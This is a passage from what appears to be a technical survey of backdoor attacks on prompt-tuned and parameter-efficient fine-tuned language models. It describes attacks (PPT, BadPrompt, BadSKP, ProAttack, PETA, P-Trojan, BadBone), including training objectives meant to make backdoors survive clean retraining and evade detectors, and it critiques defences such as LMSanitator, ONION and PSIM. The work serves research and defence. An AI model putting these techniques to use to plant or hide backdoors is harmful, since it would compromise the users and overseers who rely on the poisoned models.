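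The comparison probably overstates RoRA's advantage. Luong and Chen took the LoRA and full fine-tuning figures from Zhao and colleagues instead of repeating those experiments, and for RoRA they report the best of several runs. RoRA can also be sensitive to its settings: with LLaMA, switching off 5% of the original weights instead of 10% left an attack success rate of 54.1%. A user who does not know the trigger could not directly tell that the weaker setting had failed.

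Even so, the results undermine the claim that a low-rank update cannot suppress a backdoor. They also fit the evidence from prefixes, since in both cases how much of the backdoor survives depends on how the trained parameters affect the triggered output, not just on how many there are.

### Newer models and more durable triggers

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests newer models that generate text, namely Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA 3.2 (1 billion). Cui, Han and colleagues planted backdoors that made the models refuse to answer when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews from the task they had poisoned.

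| Model | Rare-token trigger, before | Rare-token trigger, after | P-Trojan, before | P-Trojan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan is the researchers' own attack. It chooses a trigger for which learning the backdoor and learning the clean task require similar changes to the model. If g_c and g_b are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss with respect to the weights, a small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately

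−η g_b · g_c

When the two gradients point in similar directions, this is negative, and clean training strengthens the backdoor.

In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan's trigger and 0.20 for the rare-token trigger. This fits the difference in survival but doesn't fully explain it, because the rare-token backdoor weakened even though its similarity was positive. The researchers measured the gradients at the final layer's output vectors instead of at the weights, and the similarity may have changed during training.

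The researchers then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67% when they updated all the weights on the new tasks alone. It stayed at 100% when they froze some of the parameters, and also when they updated all the weights but added clean film reviews to the training data. Both measures helped the model retain its skill at classifying reviews, along with the backdoor.

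These experiments did not include soft prompts or prefixes. Apparently, no study published in 2025 or 2026 has tested whether backdoors survive either method on current large models. The largest models with soft-prompt results are the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Vicuna and MPT models that Zhao and colleagues tested. On SST-2, their rare-word triggers succeeded at least 98.5% of the time under both prompt tuning and P-tuning. The researchers report no prefix results for these models, so all the evidence that prefixes can weaken a backdoor comes from BERT and RoBERTa.

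## Backdoors that depend on the prompt itself

In the attacks described so far, the attacker poisons the backbone, and the user's prompt at most weakens the backdoor by accident. Attackers can also make the prompt part of the backdoor by hiding the backdoor in a soft prompt, using the wording of a template as the trigger, or preparing a backbone for the prompt they expect the user to train. Training a new prompt removes a backdoor that was only in the old prompt, but with some poisoned backbones, the backdoor works only after the user trains a prompt.

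### A poisoned soft prompt on a clean backbone

In 2022, Du, Zhao and colleagues, in *PPT*, described an attacker who trains a soft prompt for a well-known backbone, plants a backdoor in the prompt and uploads it for others to use. The name stands for "poisoned prompt tuning". The backbone stays clean and frozen throughout. The attacker adds a second sum to the ordinary objective of prompt tuning:

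P\* = argmin_P [ Σᵢ L(g([P; Xᵢ]), Yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(g([P; Xⱼ ⊕ t]), y\*) ]

The first sum trains the prompt to classify clean inputs correctly. The second penalises it whenever an input with the trigger t gets a class other than y\*, the attacker's target class. Du and colleagues write the second sum as a count of errors, which gradient descent can't minimise directly, but they describe ordinary supervised training on the mixed data.

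They tested the attack on eight two-class tasks with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, using a prompt of 20 vectors. The trigger produced the target class on 99.2% to 100% of inputs. With clean prompts, it did so on at most 11% of inputs in the six single-text tasks and at most 44% in the two sentence-pair tasks. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were T5 on the sentence-pair tasks, where accuracy fell from 92.5% to 81.4% on one and from 76.5% to 70.8% on the other.

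A soft prompt has ample capacity for a backdoor. On film reviews, a prompt of just one vector achieved a 99% attack success rate. On a task with five classes, Du and colleagues trained a single prompt to respond to five triggers, one per class, and the attack success rate averaged at least 99.3% with every backbone. With T5, however, clean accuracy fell from 55.1% to 42.0%.

These results suggest that an ordinary user's prompt has enough capacity to counter an inherited backdoor but fails because it wasn't trained on triggered examples. The comparison is imperfect, since making a clean model respond to a rare word may be easier than cancelling a response an attacker has trained into the weights.

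The attacker's main difficulty is getting suitable training data. In the tests above, the attacker had the user's full training set, which is plausible only for public datasets. Du and colleagues also trained prompts on one dataset and used them on another. The table gives the range of results across the three backbones.

| Attacker's data | User's data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
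| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 67.9–86.6% | 31.1–97.6% |
| Toxic tweets | Offensive tweets | 80.3–82.6% | 99.8–100% |
| Email spam (Enron) | Email spam (Lingspam) | 51.5–75.7% | 99.2–100% |
| Sentence pairs (QNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 51.6–54.2% | 89.7–100% |
| Short film reviews | Spam and toxicity, four datasets | 18.1–70.3% | 83.2–100% |

The success rates are mostly high, but few users would keep a spam filter that is right only half the time. Many of the classifiers in the last row mislabel most inputs even without a trigger. Their success rates are hard to interpret because a classifier that put nearly everything in the target class would score just as well. In practice, the attacker needs data very similar to the user's to produce a prompt worth adopting.

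PPT works only if the user adopts the poisoned prompt. Wei and colleagues object that users can easily train their own prompts, and this objection is decisive against PPT because a prompt trained from scratch on clean data with a clean backbone has no backdoor. The backdoor may survive if a user downloads a poisoned prompt and continues training it on clean data, but Du and colleagues did not test that case.

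### BadPrompt and retraining

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) assume in *BadPrompt* that the user also hands over the training. The user sends a few labelled examples to a service provider, which trains a model and returns it with a backdoor. The provider starts from a clean backbone, but training adjusts the backbone's weights along with the prompt. The backdoor therefore need not be in the prompt alone, despite the paper's subtitle, *Backdoor Attacks on Continuous Prompts*.

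This attack is difficult because the training set is small. With 16 examples in each of two classes, every poisoned example is 3% of the training set, and some earlier attacks reduced clean accuracy to about 50%. BadPrompt therefore takes words from the target class's examples as candidate triggers. It keeps those that a clean model strongly associates with that class, drops any that resemble examples of the other classes, and learns which of the remaining triggers suits each input.

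On five tasks with RoBERTa-large, the attack succeeded on 89.4% to 99.2% of inputs, with clean accuracy between 85.0% and 92.2%. Two poisoned examples were enough to raise the success rate above 97% on three of the tasks. Some of this success may come from the ordinary meaning of the trigger words, since Cai and colleagues select words that already make a clean model more likely to predict the target class.

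Mei and colleagues, who developed NOTABLE, object that BadPrompt works as intended only if the user deploys the model without retraining it. They took RoBERTa-large models poisoned with each attack and retrained them on clean data with P-tuning.

| Attack, after clean retraining | SST-2 | BoolQ | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadPrompt | 60.2% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
| NOTABLE | 99.5% | 88.0% | 99.9% |

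Mei and colleagues suggest that BadPrompt weakens because it takes its triggers from one dataset, and these lose their effect when the user's data contains different words. This may explain why the attack's success rate falls, but it is also puzzling that the rate stays above that of a clean model. If the backdoor had been only in the prompt and the user had trained a new prompt, the rate should have dropped to the clean model's level.

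There are several possible reasons why it did not. Part of the backdoor may have been in the backbone's weights, or the retraining may have started from the poisoned prompt. The trigger words might also mislead a model with no backdoor. Mei and colleagues give no clean-model figure for this set-up. Their untampered BERT-base models scored 9% to 11% on the same tasks, but those tests used manual prompts and a meaningless trigger, so the scores are a poor baseline for words chosen to suggest a class. Inserting BadPrompt's triggers into a clean P-tuned RoBERTa would show how much of the remaining 49% to 66% is due to a backdoor.

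### Soft prompts computed from a graph

Some recent systems compute a new soft prompt for each question. They look up the question's subject in a knowledge graph, a network of entities and their relations, and retrieve the part of the graph around it. A graph neural network then converts that part into a vector, which the language model receives as a soft prompt along with the question and a text version of the same facts.

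*BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) first found that these systems resist simple attacks. The researchers added a malicious instruction to the graph's entry for Cornell University and asked ten questions about the university. Three systems that use only the text version refused to answer, while two with soft prompts answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the soft prompt with zeros or random numbers, the model refused again, so the protection seems to depend on the information in the soft prompt. The test covered only ten questions about one university, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

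BadSKP attacks the soft prompt through the graph. In its basic form, it leaves every model weight clean. The attacker edits the entry for a chosen entity and adds up to 15 false entries around it, with text optimised to shift the resulting soft prompt. Questions about that entity then trigger the backdoor. With LLaMA 2-7B, the attack made one system refuse 93% to 100% of such questions and the other 70% to 88%, while attacks that relied on text alone caused refusals at most 13% of the time. The attack also worked at least 80% of the time in the first system with LLaMA 3, Qwen3 and a Mistral model. Text-only attacks succeeded 33% to 88% of the time when the goal was to produce irrelevant answers, so the refusals are clearer evidence that targeting the soft prompt makes a difference.

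In a stronger version, the attacker also supplies the module that computes the soft prompt. The training objective includes the term

1 − cos(∇L_clean, ∇L_backdoor)

which is smallest when the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point the same way. P-Trojan uses a similar idea to make clean training preserve a backdoor. After the user had fine-tuned the module on clean data, the attack still succeeded 87% to 100% of the time.

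The poisoned graph was still in place, so that result does not show that the module kept a backdoor. The graph alone had achieved 88% to 100% in the same system with a clean module. Retraining the module does not remove the false entries from the graph, but a module trained from scratch might respond to them differently, because Lyu and colleagues optimised the text for a module they knew.

### The template's wording as the trigger

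An attacker who controls the training data for prompt-based fine-tuning does not need to insert a trigger into the text. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes ProAttack, which uses the wording of the prompt template as the trigger. The attacker wraps some examples of the target class in one template and all the other examples in another. Every label is correct and the text inside the templates is unchanged, so a person checking the data would find no mislabelled examples or strange strings.

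Suppose the training set has 16 positive and 16 negative reviews, and the target class is "positive". The attacker puts ten of the positive reviews after "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" and uses "This sentence has a ___ sentiment" for the other 22. In training, the question always goes with a positive label, so the model can learn to answer "positive" whenever it sees the question. The loss is the ordinary one, summed over both groups of examples:

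Σ ℓ(f(x_c), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x_p), y\*)

Here x_c is an example in the ordinary template, and x_p is an example in the trigger template. The true class of every x_p is the target class y\*.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack with 16 examples per class on four tasks and 24 on a fifth. Its success rate ranged from 83.5% to 100% with BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, XLNet-large and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the number of poisoned examples for each model and task to suit the attack. That number made a large difference for BERT-large on film reviews.

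| Poisoned examples, out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 41.1% |
| 6 | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 80.4% | 99.6% |

The 12.8% in the first row suggests that the change of wording alone misleads BERT on few reviews. GPT-Neo started at 52.2% with two poisoned examples, which may mean it is more sensitive to wording in general. The paper's text overstates GPT-Neo's results. It gives a success rate above 95% on four tasks with six poisoned examples, but the paper's table shows 63.8% for one of them, a set of film reviews called MR.

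The attack reduced accuracy in 14 of the 20 combinations, by up to 13.6 points, compared with a clean model trained with a template. The uneven split of templates may be one reason. In the example above, the ordinary template appears with 16 negative reviews and only six positive ones, which could bias the model towards "negative". Zhao and colleagues emphasise that accuracy often rises, but they compare the poisoned model with one trained without a template.

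ProAttack places the backdoor in the weights of the fine-tuned model, and the researchers did not test whether it survives retraining with another prompt. A user who has the training data can easily clean it by putting every example into the same template, because the poisoning is only in the wording around the examples.

The attacker also needs to control the prompt's wording when the model is in use. The tests replace the ordinary template with the trigger template, but a deployed filter would normally add its own template. An outside attacker could only put the trigger wording inside the message, where it would appear alongside the filter's template.

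### Preparing a backbone for the user's tuning

The remaining attacks return to the poisoned backbone, but the attacker now rehearses what the user will do. Hong and Wang (2023), in *Fewer is More*, call their attack PETA (parameter-efficient trojan attack). It has a two-level objective:

min_θ L_atk(θ, δ\*(θ)), where δ\*(θ) = argmin_δ L_peft(θ, δ)

Here θ is the backbone's weights and δ is the small set of parameters the user will add and train. The inner problem simulates the user training δ on clean data with θ frozen. The outer problem optimizes θ so that, with the trained δ in place, the model assigns clean inputs to the right class and triggered inputs to the attacker's class.

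Solving this exactly would require retraining δ after every change to θ. Hong and Wang instead alternate, updating δ with θ fixed and then θ with δ fixed. The attacker then discards δ and publishes the backbone. The user adds new, randomly initialized parameters and trains them on clean data.

PETA covers prefix tuning, LoRA and adapters (small trainable layers inserted into the backbone). Hong and Wang did not test prompt tuning. All their experiments used RoBERTa-base with a classification head.

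The attacker knows the task and the tuning method. In the main experiments, the simulation uses the same clean dataset that the user later trains on. Under these conditions, the attack succeeded on 97.3% to 100% of inputs after prefix tuning, across three tasks and three kinds of trigger. With LoRA and adapters, it succeeded on more than 91% of inputs, except in one LoRA case, where it succeeded on 33.2%.

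This is much higher than the 58.8% average that survived P-tuning v2 on film reviews in the earlier comparison with RoBERTa-large. But when that attacker also had the user's data, the average was 90.7%. Much of PETA's advantage may therefore come from the data and not from the two-level objective.

Experiments in which the user trained LoRA on different data from the attacker's are a fairer test of the objective. In these, Hong and Wang compared PETA with two ordinary ways of poisoning the backbone, and PETA did better in three of four cases. For example, when the attacker prepared for news articles and the user classified tweets by topic, PETA scored 99.9% and the others about 43%. In the fourth case, where the attacker prepared for short film reviews and the user classified long ones, PETA scored 20.1% and the others 75.3% and 98.9%. Hong and Wang attribute this failure to the length of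 the reviews, but that can't be the whole reason, since the other attacks were tested on reviews of the same length.

An attacker's wrong guess about the tuning method also matters, but only when the attacker expected prefix tuning. Hong and Wang tested this on film reviews with a trigger based on writing style. Backbones prepared for LoRA or adapters kept attack success rates of 93% to 97% when the user chose a different method. For backbones prepared for prefix tuning, the rate fell to 25.5% under LoRA and 39.2% under adapters.

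A related experiment suggests why. After the user's training, Hong and Wang removed the trained parameters, kept the classification head, and measured the attack again.

| Trigger | Prefix tuning | Prefix removed | LoRA | LoRA removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 100% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing style | 97.6% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Sentence structure | 99.7% | 46.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% |

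With LoRA, the attack worked on the poisoned backbone without the trained parameters, but with prefix tuning it worked much less well once the prefix was removed, even though the user had trained that prefix only on clean reviews.

Hong and Wang attribute this to the new head no longer matching the backbone's original outputs. But for the style and structure triggers, accuracy on clean reviews was slightly higher without the prefix, so the mismatch would have to affect mainly triggered inputs. It seems more likely that the two-level training made the backdoor depend partly on having a prefix.

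Training some of the backbone's own weights can weaken PETA. Hong and Wang tried this with LoRA and the sentence-structure trigger. Unfreezing the last five layers lowered the attack's success rate to about 56%, and training the attention weights of a single well-chosen layer lowered it further. The best layer was usually between the seventh and tenth of the twelve, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which layer works best.

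### A backdoor that needs both a prompt and a trigger

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes this dependence further, in image models. In the visual version of prompt tuning, the prompt is a border of pixels around the image, which the user trains while leaving the image classifier frozen. A fixed table maps each class of the new task to one of the classifier's original classes, much as a verbalizer maps classes to label words.

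The attacker alternates between two stages. The first trains a border for the expected task, with the backbone frozen. The second freezes the border and trains the backbone to minimise

ℓ = γ ℓ_t + β ℓ_c + α ℓ_p

The term ℓ_t makes the model assign bordered images with the trigger, a small white square, to the target class. The term ℓ_c keeps its predictions correct on other bordered images, and ℓ_p preserves the backbone's accuracy on its original task, without a border. Two rounds are enough. The user later trains a new border on other images.

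On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered images with a poisoned ResNet50 backbone. With a clean backbone, the model assigned 12.44% of triggered images to the target class. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 91.0% with the poisoned backbone and 51.6% with the clean one, so a user comparing the two would prefer the poisoned one. Its accuracy was higher because the attacker had in effect already trained it on the user's task.

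This gain also changes how to judge repairs. Yang and colleagues count a pruning method called CLP as a failure because, although it removed the backdoor from a smaller model, ResNet18, it cut accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%. But a clean ResNet18 scores 54.1%, so the repaired model is about as accurate as one that never had a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues describe the backdoor as *dormant* until a learned prompt and a trigger occur together. To test this, they added the trigger, a white square, but not the prompt, a border, to pictures from ImageNet, the backbone's original task. The model predicted the target class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as with a clean backbone and as expected by chance among a thousand classes.

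The evidence for this dormancy is less solid than it sounds. The paper reports that ResNet50 has an error rate of 24.16% on triggered ImageNet pictures whether or not the backbone is poisoned. But the poisoned ResNet50 gets about 28% of ImageNet pictures wrong without the trigger, so if both figures were correct, adding the trigger, a white square, would make it more accurate. For each of the other two models, the clean and poisoned copies also have identical error rates to two decimal places, which suggests a mistake in the table. Dormancy is still plausible because training never paired the trigger with an image that had no border, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

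### Would it work in a language model?

For the same attack to work on text, the attacker would have to know the user's task and have similar data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, preparing the backbone with similar photographs from another collection still gave a success rate of 97.6%. Preparing it with a face dataset gave 79.3%, but accuracy on the user's task was 11.5%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

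For the backdoor to work, the user would also have to choose label words close to those the attacker expected. Yang and colleagues concede that BadBone may work less well if the user changes the table that links the classes. A verbalizer is such a table, and it is easier to change than most. A new classification head removes the need for label words, but PETA shows that an attacker can prepare for a new head.

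The backdoor would work with other users' soft prompts only if prompts trained for the same task affect the backbone in similar ways. This seems to hold for images, where a backbone prepared for a border responded to the trigger 97.3% of the time when the user trained a square patch instead. But soft prompts vary in length, position and starting values, and PETA failed to carry over from prefix tuning to LoRA, which shows that the form of tuning can matter a great deal.

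Finally, the backbone would have to behave normally when the trigger appears in text without a trained prompt. Attention lets every position draw on both the prompt and the trigger, so a transformer could in principle respond only when both are present. PETA is a partial example in a language model. Its success rate dropped when Hong and Wang removed the prefix, but the backdoor still worked 46% to 83% of the time.

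### Testing a backbone before adapting it

The table sets out where each attack places its backdoor and what a newly trained prompt does to it.

| Attack | Where the backdoor is | Effect of training a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPT | The soft prompt | Removes it, if the user starts from scratch |
| BadPrompt | The prompt and possibly the backbone | 49–66% success after clean retraining |
| BadSKP | The graph, and possibly the module that reads it | Leaves the poisoned graph in place |
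| ProAttack | The fine-tuned model's weights | Not tested |
| PETA | The backbone | 93–100% success on film reviews when the attacker guesses the method |
| BadBone (images) | The backbone | Makes the backdoor work |

The last row matters most to anyone screening models before use. A tester can look for a backdoor like BToP's in the downloaded model by inserting candidate strings into ordinary text and checking for an unusual change in the output. This test misses a dormant backdoor even if the tester tries the right trigger. A clean result on the bare backbone therefore rules out only backdoors that work without a prompt.

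The tester has to train a prompt before looking for triggers. It need not be the exact prompt the attacker had in mind, as the result with the square patch shows, and training one is quick. On ResNet18, each pass over the data took about half a minute, compared with 32 minutes for a pass of poisoning. But the prompt has to be for the task the attacker prepared for, which the maintainers of a public hub can't know. Users can test with the task they plan to use, though anyone adapting one backbone to several tasks would need to repeat the test for each.

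Testing the adapted model may still miss the backdoor. Yang and colleagues ran three detectors on six poisoned CIFAR-10 models with the trained prompt in place. Two detectors classified all six models as clean, and the third reliably flagged only two. The researchers attribute this to dormancy, but the prompt was present during the tests. Only the trigger was missing, as in any search for an unknown backdoor.

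## Detecting and suppressing the backdoor while the backbone stays frozen

Freezing the backbone preserves the attacker's backdoor, including any traits that make it recognisable. A trigger that always forces the same output vector, or the same class with near-total confidence, stands out because ordinary words don't do this. The user can therefore look for this effect in the downloaded model and expect a similar one in the finished classifier.

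Two defences rely on this. LMSanitator, from Wei and colleagues' paper of the same name, searches for the attacker's predefined vectors. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* introduces PSIM, which trains a classifier to be unsure and then looks for inputs on which it remains confident.

### Searching for the vector instead of the trigger

Many earlier detectors try to reconstruct the trigger by picking a class the attacker might want and searching for words that push every input into it. The search is difficult because words are discrete, so an algorithm can't change a word slightly and check whether the result improves. Wei and colleagues ran a leading method of this kind, PICCOLO, on 12 types of language model poisoned with POR. It converged on a candidate trigger for five of them, but none of the candidates was a real trigger.

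LMSanitator searches for the output vector that a planted trigger produces, rather than for the trigger itself. It relies on the trigger moving a sentence's output far from its usual place and moving the outputs of different sentences to almost the same point.

The search, which Wei and colleagues call *mining*, uses two frozen copies of the backbone. Both receive the same clean sentences, but one copy also receives seven trainable vectors, inserted among the word vectors at a random position. Most words consist of one to three tokens, so seven vectors can imitate a trigger of up to three words. Training adjusts only these vectors, to minimise

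L = λ_D L_D + λ_div L_div + λ_P L_P

The distance loss L_D is −MSE(F, F₀), where F is the output with the inserted vectors and F₀ is the output without them, so it falls as the two outputs move apart. The diversity loss L_div falls as the outputs for different sentences become more alike. The path loss L_P falls as the inserted vectors move away from those found in earlier searches. The three λ weight these losses.

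The search adjusts vectors rather than words, so ordinary gradient descent works, but searches from many starting points fail. With a single vector planted in RoBERTa-large, about one attempt in 20 succeeded at first. LMSanitator therefore restarts many times from the vectors of different real words. It also takes large steps at the start of each search and cuts them to a hundredth of their size once the gradient becomes steep. On BERT-base, 1,000 searches without the path loss found only two distinct vectors, whereas the full method found three in 53 searches.

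*Filtering* removes false alarms, since a search can produce a strange output even in a clean model. LMSanitator discards a result if the inserted vectors contain numbers outside the range of real word vectors, or if the outputs for different sentences are still dissimilar. If any result from 30 searches passes both checks, LMSanitator treats the backbone as poisoned. The user can then discard the backbone, or run about 1,000 searches to collect as many of the attacker's vectors as possible and use the model with a monitor.

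*Monitoring* takes place while the classifier is in use. For each input, LMSanitator counts how many numbers in the output f have the same sign as the corresponding numbers in a recovered vector v:

N = Σₙ 1[sign(fₙ) = sign(vₙ)]

If more than 80% of the signs match, the monitor treats the input as triggered. It then tries deleting each word in turn, then longer runs of words, until the match disappears. The classifier labels the remaining text, so the user still gets an answer.

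The monitor reads the output of the prompt-tuned or prefix-tuned model, so each clean input needs only one pass. In four prefix-tuned models, monitoring added 7% to 20% to the running time. Passing every input through the bare backbone first would have roughly doubled it. Relying on the tuned model's output depends on the backbone staying frozen, because the recovered vectors come from the bare backbone and would be unreliable for a model whose weights had changed.

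### Why a clean input almost never matches

Suppose each sign in a clean output matches the recovered vector with probability one half, independently of the others. For a base-size model with 768 output numbers, the expected number of matches is 384, with a standard deviation of √768 / 2, or about 13.9. The 80% threshold is 614 matches, 16.6 standard deviations above the expected number. Wei and colleagues put the chance of exceeding it at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁶, and at 2.6 × 10⁻⁸⁸ for a large model with 1,024 output numbers.

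Clean sentences tend to share some signs, so real outputs don't behave like coin flips. An attacker who knew the usual signs could choose a vector that resembles them, but Wei and colleagues found that this raised the chance of a match at each position to 75% at most. At 75%, the expected count is 576 with a standard deviation of 12, so the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations above the expected count. The chance of a false alarm is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about one clean input in 1,900.

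Even this calculation treats the positions as independent, which they probably aren't, so the measured match rates are better evidence. In most cases, clean inputs matched on fewer than 70% of signs and triggered inputs on more than 90%. Across four tests, monitoring lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

### How much LMSanitator finds

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator's backdoor detection on 960 models, half clean and half poisoned with BToP, NeuBA, POR and a version of POR for finding names in text. LMSanitator classified 92.8% of the models correctly. Accuracy was 98.0% for BERT-base but 85.4% for RoBERTa-large, where the search is harder.

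In total, the detector missed 40 of 480 poisoned models and flagged 29 of 480 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 6%. That rate matters when few models are poisoned. If one download in a hundred had a backdoor, the detector would flag about 92 of the 100 poisoned models in a batch of 10,000 and about 600 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 13% of the flagged models would be poisoned. A flag is a good enough reason to choose another model, but weak evidence against whoever uploaded it. The researchers tuned the detector's thresholds for each type of model on five copies that they had poisoned with BToP.

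In a longer search of 42 poisoned models, LMSanitator recovered 239 of 252 planted vectors, or 94.8%. It also found some vectors the attacker had not planned, which were blends that appear when two triggers occur together. On the two NeuBA backbones published on Hugging Face, it found 11 of the 12 planted vectors. On one consumer graphics card, detection took 7 minutes for BERT-base and 16 minutes for RoBERTa-large, and the longer search took about 3.5 and 11 hours respectively.

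The researchers then added monitoring to the 72 combinations of attack, backbone and task whose undefended success rates appear earlier. The attack success rate fell below 1% in 40 of them and below 5% in 50. The results varied greatly between attacks:

| Attack and tuning method | Combinations | Below 1% with the defence | Highest rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, P-tuning | 24 | 22 | 26.7% |
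| POR, P-tuning v2 | 24 | 15 | 23.6% |
| NeuBA, P-tuning v2 | 24 | 3 | 37.1% |

Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA's triggers sometimes produce vectors outside the set the defender has collected. Some of the remaining errors may also come from the disturbance that any stray word causes.

These rates assume that the defender has every planted vector. Before the test, the researchers added by hand any vectors the search had missed, reasoning that an attacker can't know which ones the defender found. But under their own threat model, the attacker can query the finished classifier, and could find any trigger that still works by trying each in turn. One working trigger is enough for a success, so a single missing vector could leave the rate almost unchanged. The longer search missed 13 vectors, so up to 13 of the 42 models would have kept a working trigger.

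The defence also worked unevenly when the task was to find names. Wei and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. For prefix-tuned BERT-large, a trigger cut F1 by 83 points on one dataset and 86 on another. With the defence, the trigger caused no loss on the first dataset but still cut F1 by 62 points on the second.

LMSanitator relies on a trigger producing one fixed output on the bare backbone, so it would miss a backdoor that stays dormant without a trained prompt. Backdoors with less concentrated outputs can also escape detection, but in Wei and colleagues' tests, those that escaped lost much of their control over the label.

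### Deleting unlikely words

A much simpler defence ignores the backbone altogether. ONION, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a separate language model to measure a text's *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ))

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability that the language model gives to the i-th of n words, so unlikely text has high perplexity. ONION tries deleting each word in turn, and if the perplexity drops sharply, it removes that word as a possible trigger. This exposes a meaningless string in the middle of a film review, but not a trigger that is an ordinary sentence.

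Wei and colleagues compared LMSanitator with a simplified version of ONION that removes any word whose deletion lowers perplexity. The triggers were rare strings of letters, which should suit ONION best. On RTE with BToP and RoBERTa-base, ONION reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 35.7%, and LMSanitator reduced it to 0.6%. On Yelp with POR and RoBERTa-large, the rate fell from 86.7% to 66.3% with ONION and to 23.6% with LMSanitator. Across four such tests, ONION also lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, probably because it deletes useful words too.

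### A module that stays unsure about clean text

The poisoned sample identification module (PSIM) uses a poisoned model's confidence to identify poisoned inputs. When an input contains a trigger that an attacker has tied to a class, the model tends to give that class a probability close to 100%. Ordinary classifiers are often confident about clean reviews too, so confidence alone does not distinguish poisoned reviews from clean ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second module from the same poisoned backbone on the user's own texts with randomly assigned labels.

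If a review is equally likely to carry either label, and the module gives "positive" a probability p, the expected loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = ½, so training pushes the module's confidence on clean reviews towards 50%. As in ordinary clean tuning, these texts don't contain the trigger, so training does little to weaken the trigger's link to the attacker's class. If the module's confidence on an input exceeds a threshold, usually 70%, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, the user's normal classifier labels it.

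The table shows results on SST-2 film reviews for a backbone that the attacker had poisoned using similar data and the user then adapted with P-tuning. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Backbone and trigger | No defence | PSIM | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, rare word | 99.3% / 92.1% | 5.0% / 90.2% | 20.5% / 90.7% |
| BERT-large, sentence | 99.3% / 92.9% | 17.4% / 86.8% | 91.5% / 91.0% |
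| BERT-large, structure | 88.0% / 91.3% | 39.7% / 86.0% | 84.7% / 90.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, rare word | 100% / 94.0% | 0% / 93.9% | 19.8% / 91.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, sentence | 98.6% / 94.7% | 0.2% / 94.7% | 93.7% / 92.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, structure | 72.7% / 94.0% | 10.6% / 93.4% | 84.5% / 91.7% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 100% / 95.5% | 0% / 94.3% | 21.0% / 88.7% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% / 95.6% | 0% / 94.0% | 94.2% / 90.3% |
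| LLaMA, structure | 87.0% / 93.0% | 43.8% / 91.5% | 74.4% / 90.2% |

PSIM has a lower attack success rate than ONION in every row. The difference is largest for sentence triggers, which ONION hardly affects because no single word in them looks out of place. Structure triggers are harder for PSIM, perhaps because the same structure can occur in the user's texts.

PSIM lowered BERT's clean accuracy (CA) by 6.1 points with the sentence trigger and 5.4 with the structure trigger, so the paper's claim that it filters triggered inputs "without compromising CA" holds for RoBERTa but not for BERT. The largest loss was on CoLA, where a fully fine-tuned BERT dropped from 83.8% to 74.1%. Presumably the module's confidence stayed high on some clean inputs, so it rejected them. On a BERT backbone without a backdoor, where the defence has no benefit, PSIM lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

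Zhao and colleagues set the threshold by hand and list this as a limitation. They also write that setting it too high tends to reduce clean accuracy, but a higher threshold rejects fewer inputs, so it should instead let more triggered inputs through. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only how many clean inputs the system rejects.

The module's tuning method also matters. With BERT and the rare-word trigger, a module trained with P-tuning left an attack success rate of 5.0%, compared with 15.4% for LoRA and 27.5% for P-tuning v2. A fully fine-tuned module left a rate of 3.6% but reduced clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

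All of these attacks tie a trigger to a class the attacker already knows. The researchers did not test BToP, NeuBA or POR, whose triggers need not produce high confidence. In the earlier example with invented label-word vectors, the strongest pair of predefined vectors gave their classes probabilities of 91% and 87%, and the second pair gave theirs 62% and 52%. If random-label training left these scores unchanged, a 70% threshold would catch the first pair and miss the second, although both can change a review's label.

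### Masking words when examples are few

A user with 16 examples per class has little data for setting thresholds or estimating what normal inputs look like. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduces *masking-differential prompting* (MDP), which uses those few examples as reference points. MDP relies on the observation that hiding one word of a clean review usually changes the prediction little, while hiding the trigger changes it a lot.

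MDP first passes each training example through the model and stores the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary at the blank. These stored distributions a₁, a₂ and so on are the *anchors*. For a new input x with distribution k, it computes the distance to every anchor:

d(x) = [D_KL(k ‖ a₁), D_KL(k ‖ a₂), …]

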